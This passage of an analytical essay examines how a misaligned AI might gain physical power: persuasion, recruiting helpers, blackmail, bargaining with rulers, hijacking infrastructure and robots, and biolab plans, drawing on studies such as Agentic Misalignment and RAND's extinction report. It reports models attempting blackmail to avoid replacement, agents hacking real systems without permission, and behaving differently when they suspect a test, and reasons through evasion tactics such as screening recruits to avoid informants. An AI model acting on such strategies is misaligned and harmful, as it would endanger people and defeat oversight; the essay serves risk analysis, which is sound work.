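AI's measured advantage over people in persuasion lies largely in delivering information, which matters less for getting people to act. An AI that wants believers would probably do better to find people who already half agree than to argue with those who don't. British results may also not hold elsewhere. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind, tested a Gemini model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model changed beliefs and behaviour in conversations about public policy, finance and health, but the results differed between countries and topics. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

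### The users who defended GPT-4o

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a case in which a model won supporters without planning to. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, with GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o less than 24 hours later, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). In January 2026 OpenAI said it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and a petition against the withdrawal gathered more than 21,900 signatures.

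The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* asks readers to imagine what a clever AI could do if it were trying to raise such an army of supporters. But the protesters' motives were mixed. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the campaign, found that many people had built their work around the model, while others saw it as a unique companion and grieved for it. Losing the choice of model helped turn these complaints into protest. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that users also argued about notice periods and their rights as customers. Some of this happens whenever a company discontinues a popular product, but the grief is less ordinary. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that an attachment strong enough to make users oppose a model's withdrawal is itself a safety concern.

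The episode shows that a model can acquire defenders by accident and that a company may give in to them within a day. But their influence was limited, and OpenAI did not back down when it retired the model again. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work. By the time of the second retirement, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If that is a share of all ChatGPT users, it could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

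None of this involved physical help beyond typing. The protesters could not have kept GPT-4o running themselves, because its weights, the numbers that make up the model, stayed on OpenAI's servers. If a model smuggled out its own weights, its supporters could help in much more practical ways, such as by running it.

### People under threat

To blackmail someone, an AI must find or invent a damaging secret, convince the victim that it will expose them, and make giving in look safer than calling the police. It can then use that person's access for as long as the fear lasts. A frightened engineer, for example, might open a gate or ignore an alarm. But a resentful victim has good reason to look for a way out, so blackmail suits a single act better than years of service.

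Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known tests, in which each of 16 models played an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to replace the assistant that afternoon. When given a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict, no model attempted blackmail.

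The researchers designed the story to leave few alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the board was out of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. So the percentages can't be used to forecast how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary work.

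Some models may also have recognised that they were being tested. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting, it attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being evaluated. Instructing it not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate in the main test from 96% to 37%.

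The tests measured only whether models would send a threat. They could not show whether the threat would work, because the executive was fictional. Real people sometimes pay blackmailers, but they also refuse, confess or call the police.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has attempted blackmail in this test. It also says that training on similar scenarios can suppress the behaviour in the test without improving conduct elsewhere, and that Anthropic's checks cannot rule out catastrophic action by a model. The AISI incident is a reason to take that caveat seriously, since it involved Mythos 5, which is newer than Haiku 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures in experiments with recent models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

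### Bargaining with a ruler

A ruler could give an AI far more than any private helper could. To bargain with a ruler, the AI needs a private way to communicate, something the ruler wants, and a reason for the ruler to expect it to keep its side of the deal.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, accept the sceptics' point that a rogue AI would depend on human labour and industry until robots improved, but argue that it would not need to win over everyone. Where power is concentrated, it could influence the leader, who directs everyone below. It could offer a dictator technological or political advantages in return for actions that further its goals, or use hacking to get money and blackmail material. It could then steer policy towards more data centres, weaker regulation of AI and faster progress in robotics, so that it depended less on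 people over time. They add that autocracies may be more likely to let an AI gain this influence because they lack checks on the ruler.

Much of this argument relies on superhuman persuasion, which an AI may not need to strike a bargain with a government. Governments often help people they distrust to hurt a rival. In 1917 Germany let Lenin cross its territory by train, hoping he would take Russia out of the war. An AI inside one country's leading company that offered its designs to another government would look rather like a defector, and that government could ask for one working design before giving anything in return.

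Bengio and colleagues themselves argue that bargains between people and AI last only while neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, so an AI would probably keep its deal with a dictator only until it could take over. A dictator has good reason to suspect this, since many have lost power to a general they promoted. If the AI ran on the dictator's own computers, the dictator could also switch it off. The AI would have to stay useful and seem dependent for years, while the dictator's officials kept obeying orders that served the AI.

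Approaching a ruler is also risky for the AI, because a ruler who refuses has still learned part of the plan. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI might build trust long before it asked for anything, or nudge a ruler who was already choosing between two options. A nudge would be very hard to detect, but it could only lead the ruler to an option already under consideration. Nobody has tested any of this with a real leader, and the argument relies on an analogy with human politics.

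### From a signature to a crime

The persuasion experiments measured acts that required people to give only a few pence or an email address. The petition study also included a small test of effort, in which participants could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. Talking to an AI added 2.3 clicks on average, and even this increase was no longer statistically significant when Hackenburg and colleagues left out one of the eight petitions. One clicking task is limited evidence, but it gives no sign that the effect on signatures carries over to work that takes effort, let alone to crime.

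People sometimes commit crimes because a stranger they never see tells them to. By 2004, people in 30 American states had reported more than 70 phone calls in which a man posing as a police officer told managers of restaurants and shops to strip-search an employee. Nobody knows how many managers hung up, so the success rate is unknown.

The psychologist Stanley Milgram measured how often people refused orders in his obedience experiments of the early 1960s. With the experimenter in the room, 26 of 40 participants went on to give what they believed was the strongest electric shock. When he gave his orders by telephone, only nine did. Some participants gave weaker shocks than he had ordered and assured him that they were obeying. An AI would usually give orders remotely too, and it would have the same difficulty checking whether people had followed them.

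A chatbot has already encouraged someone who was planning a killing. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. Police arrested him before he reached anyone, and a court sentenced him to nine years in 2023. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika, which responded approvingly when he told it that he was an assassin. He was mentally ill and had a grievance of his own, so the chatbot seems to have strengthened an existing intention, much as the models in the petition study moved people who already agreed.

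An AI that could talk to enough people would not need a high success rate. If one person in 100,000 would commit a serious crime for it, asking ten million people would produce 100 recruits. But if one in 10,000 of those who refused told the police, there would be about 1,000 reports, or ten for every recruit. The AI could reduce the number of reports by getting to know people through ordinary conversation and making the dangerous request only to the few who seemed willing. A chatbot that millions of people already use is much better placed to do this than an agent writing to strangers, most of whom would never reply.

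Both rates are invented for the arithmetic, and no study has measured either. Recruits found this way would also have a grievance or a strong attachment, but not necessarily useful skills. An AI that needed a virologist or a power-station operator would be searching among thousands of people instead of millions, so at a rate of one in 100,000 it would probably find nobody.

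## Taking over machines that already exist

An AI that could not recruit a power station's operator might break into the station's computers instead. Software already opens valves, moves robot arms and steers drones, and these machines will usually carry out an intruder's commands just as they would their owner's. An intruder can often stop a machine with a few wrong commands, but using it requires sending the right commands for as long as the work lasts, while someone supplies materials and repairs faults and the owner doesn't take back control. Almost every known cyberattack on physical equipment has only stopped or damaged it.

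### What an intruder would gain

An AI could have the quickest effect by taking over power grids. Operators use computers in control rooms, which may be many miles away, to open and close circuit breakers, the large switches that connect parts of a grid. An intruder in those computers can black out a region. Keeping a power station running is harder, because staff bring in fuel, fix leaks and replace worn parts, and separate safety equipment shuts the plant down when temperatures or pressures go out of range. An AI would also gain little electricity by taking over a station, since a data centre on the grid is already supplied.

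A car factory contains hundreds of robots, but each one welds or lifts a particular part that a fixture holds in the right place. To make something else, people have to install new tools, bring in different materials and test the results. An intruder could more easily alter a design file, so that the factory's own workers built a flaw or a hidden back door into its normal product. An AI that only needed parts could order them from one of the many workshops that accept designs online.

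Vehicles are already open to remote attack. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek cut the power to a Jeep on a motorway from miles away, with a journalist at the wheel, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. An intruder who controlled many driverless cars could block roads, as dozens of Waymo's driverless taxis did by accident during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Using them to move goods would be harder, because people load, charge and unload the vehicles.

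Small drones usually fly for less than an hour before somebody has to change the battery. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with 117 small drones that its agents had hidden in lorries. The drivers who took the lorries close to the airfields apparently did not know what they were carrying.

Remote-controlled laboratories are closer to general-purpose tools. Customers send instructions over the internet, and machines measure, mix and heat the samples. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design about 36,000 reactions in one such laboratory, to make proteins more cheaply. People prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines. An AI might not need to hack such a laboratory, because it could pose as a customer, but the staff would see what it ordered.

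Household robots would mostly let an intruder watch and listen. In February 2026 a programmer who wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a games controller found that he could also access about 7,000 vacuums in other people's homes, including their cameras. An intruder couldn't do much physical harm with a vacuum, but could use its camera to gather material for blackmail.

### Three attacks on power systems

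On 23 December 2015, intruders whom Western governments have linked to Russian military intelligence took over the control-room computers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They had been inside the networks for months. Operators at one company watched a cursor move by itself and open breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. The intruders also wiped computers, ruined devices that passed commands to substations, and flooded a call centre with calls so customers could not report the outage. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Repairing the control systems took much longer, and the companies were still running parts of their networks manually months later.

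A year later, on 17 December 2016, the same group cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for a little over an hour. This time malicious software sent the commands to a transmission substation automatically. Engineers again restored the supply by hand. In 2019 Joe Slowik, an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable the devices that protect equipment from dangerous currents, so that switching the power back on would cause physical damage. The attempt failed because of a mistake in their software. If he is right, they were hoping for an outage of weeks or months, because damaged large transformers are slow to replace.

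On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, a cyberattack on Poland's energy sector hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. At the farms, the attackers corrupted control devices, some beyond repair, and grid operators could not monitor or control the sites remotely until engineers reloaded or replaced the equipment. The farms kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked a program that would have erased the plant's computers, and the heating stayed on. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, judged that even losing the output of all the farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

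These attackers had months to prepare and probably had a state behind them, yet customers lost only a few hours of electricity in Ukraine and none in Poland. In Ukraine, staff restored power by working the equipment manually, and a more automated grid might have fewer people who know how to do that. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research laboratory for the safety of robots and other physical AI, warn that people lose their practical understanding of a process once machines run it. An attack like the one in 2015 could then cut off power for far longer, even if the attackers were no more skilled.

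### Turning disruption into control

An AI that could repeatedly disrupt infrastructure might use the threat of disruption to demand money or other concessions. In May 2021, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US east coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and took five days to restart it.

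But blackouts are a poor way to make a whole country submit. From October 2022, Russian missiles and drones did far more damage to Ukraine's power stations and substations than Russian hackers had, yet Ukraine did not surrender after four winters of attacks. Disruption would probably be more useful to an AI during a coup, when cutting off phones and television for a few hours could stop opponents from organising. A longer blackout would threaten the AI's own data centres.

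Intruders have also run equipment secretly for months. Stuxnet, a program the United States and Israel reportedly created, made uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at harmful speeds while the operators' screens displayed normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges before researchers discovered the program in 2010. Meanwhile, the Iranian staff kept the plant supplied and replaced the broken machines because they did not know anyone else was in control.

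Criminals who mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers also rely on the owners not noticing. They take some of the computing power, while the owner pays for the electricity and repairs. This kind of control would suit an AI best. Hijacked computers could run more copies of it straight away, without new tools or deliveries, and would keep working as long as the owner noticed nothing. A hijacked factory would need much more cooperation from the people inside it.

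### How well AI can break in

AISI measures this with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack. Its 32-step range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It averaged 22 steps over all ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version did better a month later.

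In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on a much harder range. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a research company, with stronger security and no planted way in. The table includes the run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Date (2026) | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
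| April | The Last Ones (company network) | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Mythos Preview | None |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
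| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The count for GPT-6 Astra excludes one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, so money would not be much of an obstacle.

AISI also estimates the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend.

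The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. In The Last Ones, the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no people responding to alerts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits, including a Windows security feature that was off and a setup mistake that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking in all the Zero Energy runs. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

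AI models may be improving more slowly at staying hidden than at breaking into systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, reported a sharp increase in hacking ability and found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets. But GPT-6 Astra scored 52% for evading detection, against 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Earlier that year, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that agents gave uneven results when they repeated a task and often triggered honeypots, which are decoy systems that alert defenders to intruders. An AI that wanted to cause one blackout could tolerate these weaknesses, but poor stealth would be a serious handicap for one that wanted to run somebody's servers or factory for a year.

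### Tests on industrial equipment

Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower range in April, but a newer version passed it in May, becoming the first model to do so, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so its failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial controls.

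A test with real equipment followed in October. Booz Allen, a US consulting company, built a mock factory at its Virginia laboratory, with hundreds of devices, real industrial controllers and a robot arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reported that AI models achieved all eight of the company's attack goals (OT is operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment). In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, took administrative control and moved it. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal commands. A skilled engineer could also have used these, but the models did in one run what had taken several specialists days.

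The models had to wait for a person's approval before doing anything physical. Some defences also worked temporarily, such as a controller that rejected a command to stop and a motor setting that blocked a remote start. Booz Allen would not name the two leading models it used, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't easily repeat the test, and the company has a commercial interest in alarming results because it sells cybersecurity services.

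A model that moves a robot arm once has shown that it can get control of the arm, but not that it can run a production line. To make a product, it would have to coordinate the arm with every other machine, notice when a part was in the wrong place, and correct the error. One of Booz Allen's results is relevant to keeping control for longer. A model found that it could send commands to the factory's controllers while making the operators' screens display false information. As with Stuxnet, staff who trust their screens might keep a plant running without realising that somebody else was sending the commands.

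Frenos, an industrial security company, tested whether AI models could plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reported that three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The best model with openly downloadable weights did so in 36.2%. The models worked from information Frenos gave them, and they sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. Such a plan is useful to someone who already has access to the target system, but the study did not test whether a model could gain that access or carry out the attack.

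### Agents on real networks in 2026

AI agents reached outside systems without permission several times in 2026. In the AISI incident in July, agents targeted real people and a software project. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* described similar reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and a private security tester. OpenAI noted that the AISI test's instructions had identified the networks the agents were supposed to attack. AISI also found that one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and that later agents reused accounts it left behind.

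The agents in these incidents attacked software, accounts and websites, and no published report describes an agent gaining control of physical equipment. This is only limited reassurance, because the agents were mostly trying to solve hacking exercises and had little reason to target physical systems such as power stations.

In an intrusion that Dragos reported in May, an attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations and identify a water-sector system as a possible way into industrial controls. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached those controls. Over roughly the same period, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and put a British gas-fired plant out of action for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI. They suggest that many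 utilities are vulnerable to ordinary attackers, and the strongest current AI models are probably at least as good at intrusion.

### Hijacking robots

A hijacked robot would give an AI more than a hijacked breaker, because the robot could do physical work in places where nobody is helping the AI. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI or a person using one. If many robots shared the same security flaw, one attacker could send malicious instructions to all of them. They give the example of a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which handle a third of US container traffic, in which hijacked vehicles also keep the emergency services away. They add that repair workers might be scarce afterwards if robots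 had taken over their jobs.

RAND's total of "millions" comes from data on driverless cars, drones and mobile robots, most of which can move things or crash into them but can't open a toolbox. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They worry most about machines that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing to run a very capable AI model, but few of those exist. Their port scenario is also an act of disruption, and somebody would have to obtain and load the explosives it requires.

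Security in commercial humanoids is poor enough to make the warning credible. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several robots from Unitree, a leading Chinese manufacturer, including its G1 and H1 humanoids. Anyone within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby on its own. The same year, researchers at the security company Alias Robotics found that the G1 was sending data about itself to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its owner. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems. Bluetooth has a short range, so a remote attacker would need to control another device near the first robot.

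RAND's proposals include building each robot with only the abilities its job requires, allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, and giving authorised people a secure wireless link to steer or stop it. The last two conflict, because the cable rule restricts remote access and the wireless link provides it. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a large fleet without a permanent remote connection might mean visiting many warehouses, hospitals and homes, but that such a connection is also a security risk. A hijacker who took it over might be able to lock the owners out.

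At present, the owners have the advantage over an attacker. The research company Omdia estimates that manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, and a G1 runs for about two hours on a battery. If an attacker took over 10,000 such robots with full batteries and nobody recharged them, the attacker would get 20,000 hours of robot work, as much as 2,500 people do in one eight-hour shift. Some newer models can change their own batteries, but only while their charging stations have power and nobody interferes.

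Anyone near a robot can also press its power button, take out the battery or shut a door to block it. A G1 weighs about 35 kilograms, so an adult could usually push it over. These defences work only if somebody is there and realises what is happening, and a larger robot would be more dangerous to approach. The hijacker would also struggle to get much work out of the robots, because the models that control them still often fail with objects and places that were not in their training data.

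A few hijacked robots could still be useful in the right building. A robot that already worked in a laboratory or data centre could open a door or plug in a device, and nobody would be surprised to see it there. If an AI needed only one such act, the size of the world's robot fleet and the robot's battery life would matter very little.

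## Plans that would need only a few helpers

A hijacked robot or a single person might help an AI by opening one door. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, could achieve much more with nearly as little help. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It says such an AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the takeover threshold depends almost entirely on how capable AI is, and hardly at all on the number of robots in the world.

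### From made-to-order molecules to a laboratory

Yudkowsky has made versions of this argument for about twenty years. Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), imagined an AI that could work out how proteins fold. Proteins carry out most of the functions in living cells, and their folded shape largely determines what they do. The AI would design molecules, order them by email from commercial laboratories, and use payment, threats or deception to get one person to combine what arrived. This would produce a crude molecular machine that could build a better one, and so on, until the AI had machines that copied themselves and built whatever it specified. He thought this might take about a week.

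The idea of molecular nanotechnology, or building things with molecule-sized machines, comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised it in the 1980s. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critique by a computational physicist, quotes a later version of Yudkowsky's scenario in which each generation of machines makes the next, ending with machines made of diamond-like material. In this scenario, the human helper does very little, and the machines do all the work that robots would otherwise do. An AI that had them could seize control, hold it and survive without people.

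The 2025 book names several technologies of this kind. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call these speculative best guesses. They are more confident that a superintelligence would come close to the limits of physics than about which inventions would get it there. They also point to living things as examples of engineering at the scale of molecules. Every bacterium is a tiny machine that copies itself, so such machines are clearly possible. But bacteria took a very long time to evolve, and their existence doesn't show how quickly anyone could design a new kind.

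The two laboratory assistants might make molecular machines or a disease. A disease would require less invention, but it would kill the people who keep the AI's electricity on. Molecular machines might replace those people, but nobody has built any that come close to doing so.

Either plan works only if the AI can work out the design mostly by thinking, a few people can make it, nobody stops them, and the AI is still running afterwards. If each condition had a 50% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the plan would succeed one time in sixteen. An AI in no immediate danger of being shut down could wait for better odds.

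An AI might also have other plans. In *For FAI*, an online discussion of whether people who warn about AI should mention molecular machines, one participant argued that these were one of a dozen technologies an AI could use, so the chance that at least one would work was pretty high. If twelve independent options each had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 72%. But the options may all depend on the same condition, such as rapid invention without much experiment. If that condition had only a 10% chance of holding, the chance that any option worked could not exceed 10%, however many options there were.

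### Designing without much trial and error

Part of Yudkowsky's 2006 scenario has come true. In 2020 AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. In the scenario, molecular machines followed within a week, which did not happen. This doesn't refute him, because AlphaFold only predicts shapes and cannot plan or invent. But protein folding was evidently not the only obstacle, and researchers who design new proteins by computer still make and test many candidates.

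The dispute is about how much of this testing a superintelligence could skip. Exact calculations of how atoms bond require too much computation for more than a small number of atoms, so chemists use approximations and check them in the laboratory. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, an essay by a critic of the scenario, argues that an AI would have the same problem and need a long series of experiments. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* reaches a similar conclusion about the diamond-like version. Its author consulted Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, and found that attempts to assemble such material atom by atom had achieved very little.

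Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would have to run some physical tests. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, also part of the supplement, they argue that these tests probably would not slow a superintelligence much, and that on existing hardware it could think at least 10,000 times faster than a person.

Thinking faster does not make an experiment finish sooner. Suppose a project takes people ten years, five spent thinking and five waiting for results. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in under five hours but would still have five years of waiting. It could shorten the wait by running many experiments at once, choosing them better and learning more from each. But it could not run two experiments at once if the second depended on the result of the first. A design that needed 100 week-long experiments, each depending on the result of the last, would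 take about two years, while one that needed five would take five weeks.

Nobody knows which figure is closer, because nobody has built such a machine. Yudkowsky's critics have the better evidence, since engineering at this scale has always taken many rounds of testing, but all of it comes from human engineers. Their objection is also weaker against a plan that uses a disease, because diseases are already known to work.

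### Whether a few people could do the work

The AI's assistants would have to turn a design into a physical thing, which usually takes tacit knowledge. The largest experiment on whether AI can supply this knowledge is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions and received only safety training.

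The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in one statistical model. The results suggested that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

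The participants' habits help explain why the benefit was modest. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching somebody do it. The models often gave wrong answers in the task that involved the most design, and novices would have struggled to notice the errors. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work.

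The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. The trial was easier than real life in one respect, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to join the separate tasks into one project.

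The trial also tested a different arrangement from the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Assistants with access to a biology laboratory would probably have years of training. Nine novices completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher, so professionals would have little trouble with these techniques. The participants had to decide what to ask, whereas an AI with its own plan would give the orders, ask for photographs and correct mistakes. The trial is fair evidence that the AI of 2025 could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about what a much stronger AI could do with two experienced workers.

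Trained helpers have failed too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with science degrees, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s did not work. It later killed 13 people with poison gas on the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a similar group with AI advice could do far more damage. Their argument is convincing if the cult mainly lacked knowledge that an AI could put into words, but less so if it lacked practical skill and careful organisation.

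### Whether anyone would stop them

A plan with two helpers has far fewer possible informants than one with 300. If each of the two had a 5% chance of reporting it, there would be a 90% chance that neither did. But if the helpers were specialists, they would be much more likely than couriers to recognise what the work was for. If each had a one-in-three chance of refusing and telling someone, the chance that both stayed silent would fall to 44%. Secrecy would then depend on how well the AI had chosen, deceived or won over those two people.

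*Making Nanobots* adds that an AI could not easily hide its experiments inside innocent research, because most of what it needed to learn would be specific to molecular machines. This is a good argument that a rogue AI would struggle to hide a project it had to set up from nothing, but it is less persuasive if a company or government has asked the AI to do this research. The AI could then run the experiments openly and conceal only what it meant to do with the results. GPT-5 has already designed tens of thousands of reactions for a remote-controlled laboratory, where nobody had any reason to object.

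A plan could also fail because a supplier refuses to help. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens and refuse those orders, a precaution that Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to imitate. It is uncertain how much screening would help against an AI's own designs, since it works best against known dangers.

### RAND's study of extinction

The most systematic attempt to test such plans is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it with three scenarios. The table combines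 his account with passages of the study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Scenario | Verdict | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Even all of the 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors |
| Disease | Likelihood unknown, but the team could not rule out extinction | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them |
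| Geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate) | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear how AI would bring it about | Somebody would have to make a vast quantity of heat-trapping gas in secret |

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the goal of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. In the disease scenario, according to the study, it would also need either human help or generally capable robots. Once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down.

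The disease scenario is the only one of the three that resembles a plan needing only a few helpers. The geoengineering scenario requires a few hundred million tonnes of gas, and hiding even a tiny fraction of that would be difficult. In 2018, for example, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

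The conclusion about nuclear war concerns only extinction, and a war that left survivors could still kill billions of people. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reported that RAND thought AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", but that this could change if governments brought AI models into launch decisions. Other experts are less confident that humanity would survive a nuclear war. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reported that in October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* said nuclear war and the malicious use of AI had "extinction potential" this century, though an editorial in the journal called both unlikely. The commission stressed famine, which would reach countries far from the fighting.

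RAND set a much higher bar than a takeover requires, since an AI could gain control without killing everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works to reduce such risks, makes this point in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, using the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country then surrendered. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked over anything it did next.

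The comparison is a fair criticism of RAND's scope, but it doesn't show that a few helpers would be enough. The Dutch surrendered to an army that already occupied much of the country and could govern the rest. Two assistants with a terrible weapon might frighten a government into concessions, but they could not police a city. The Observatory also criticises RAND for assuming that an AI would need capable robots when it could hire people. This criticism seems mistaken, since the passage The Sociable quotes allows for human help as an alternative.

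### Robots in place of the helpers

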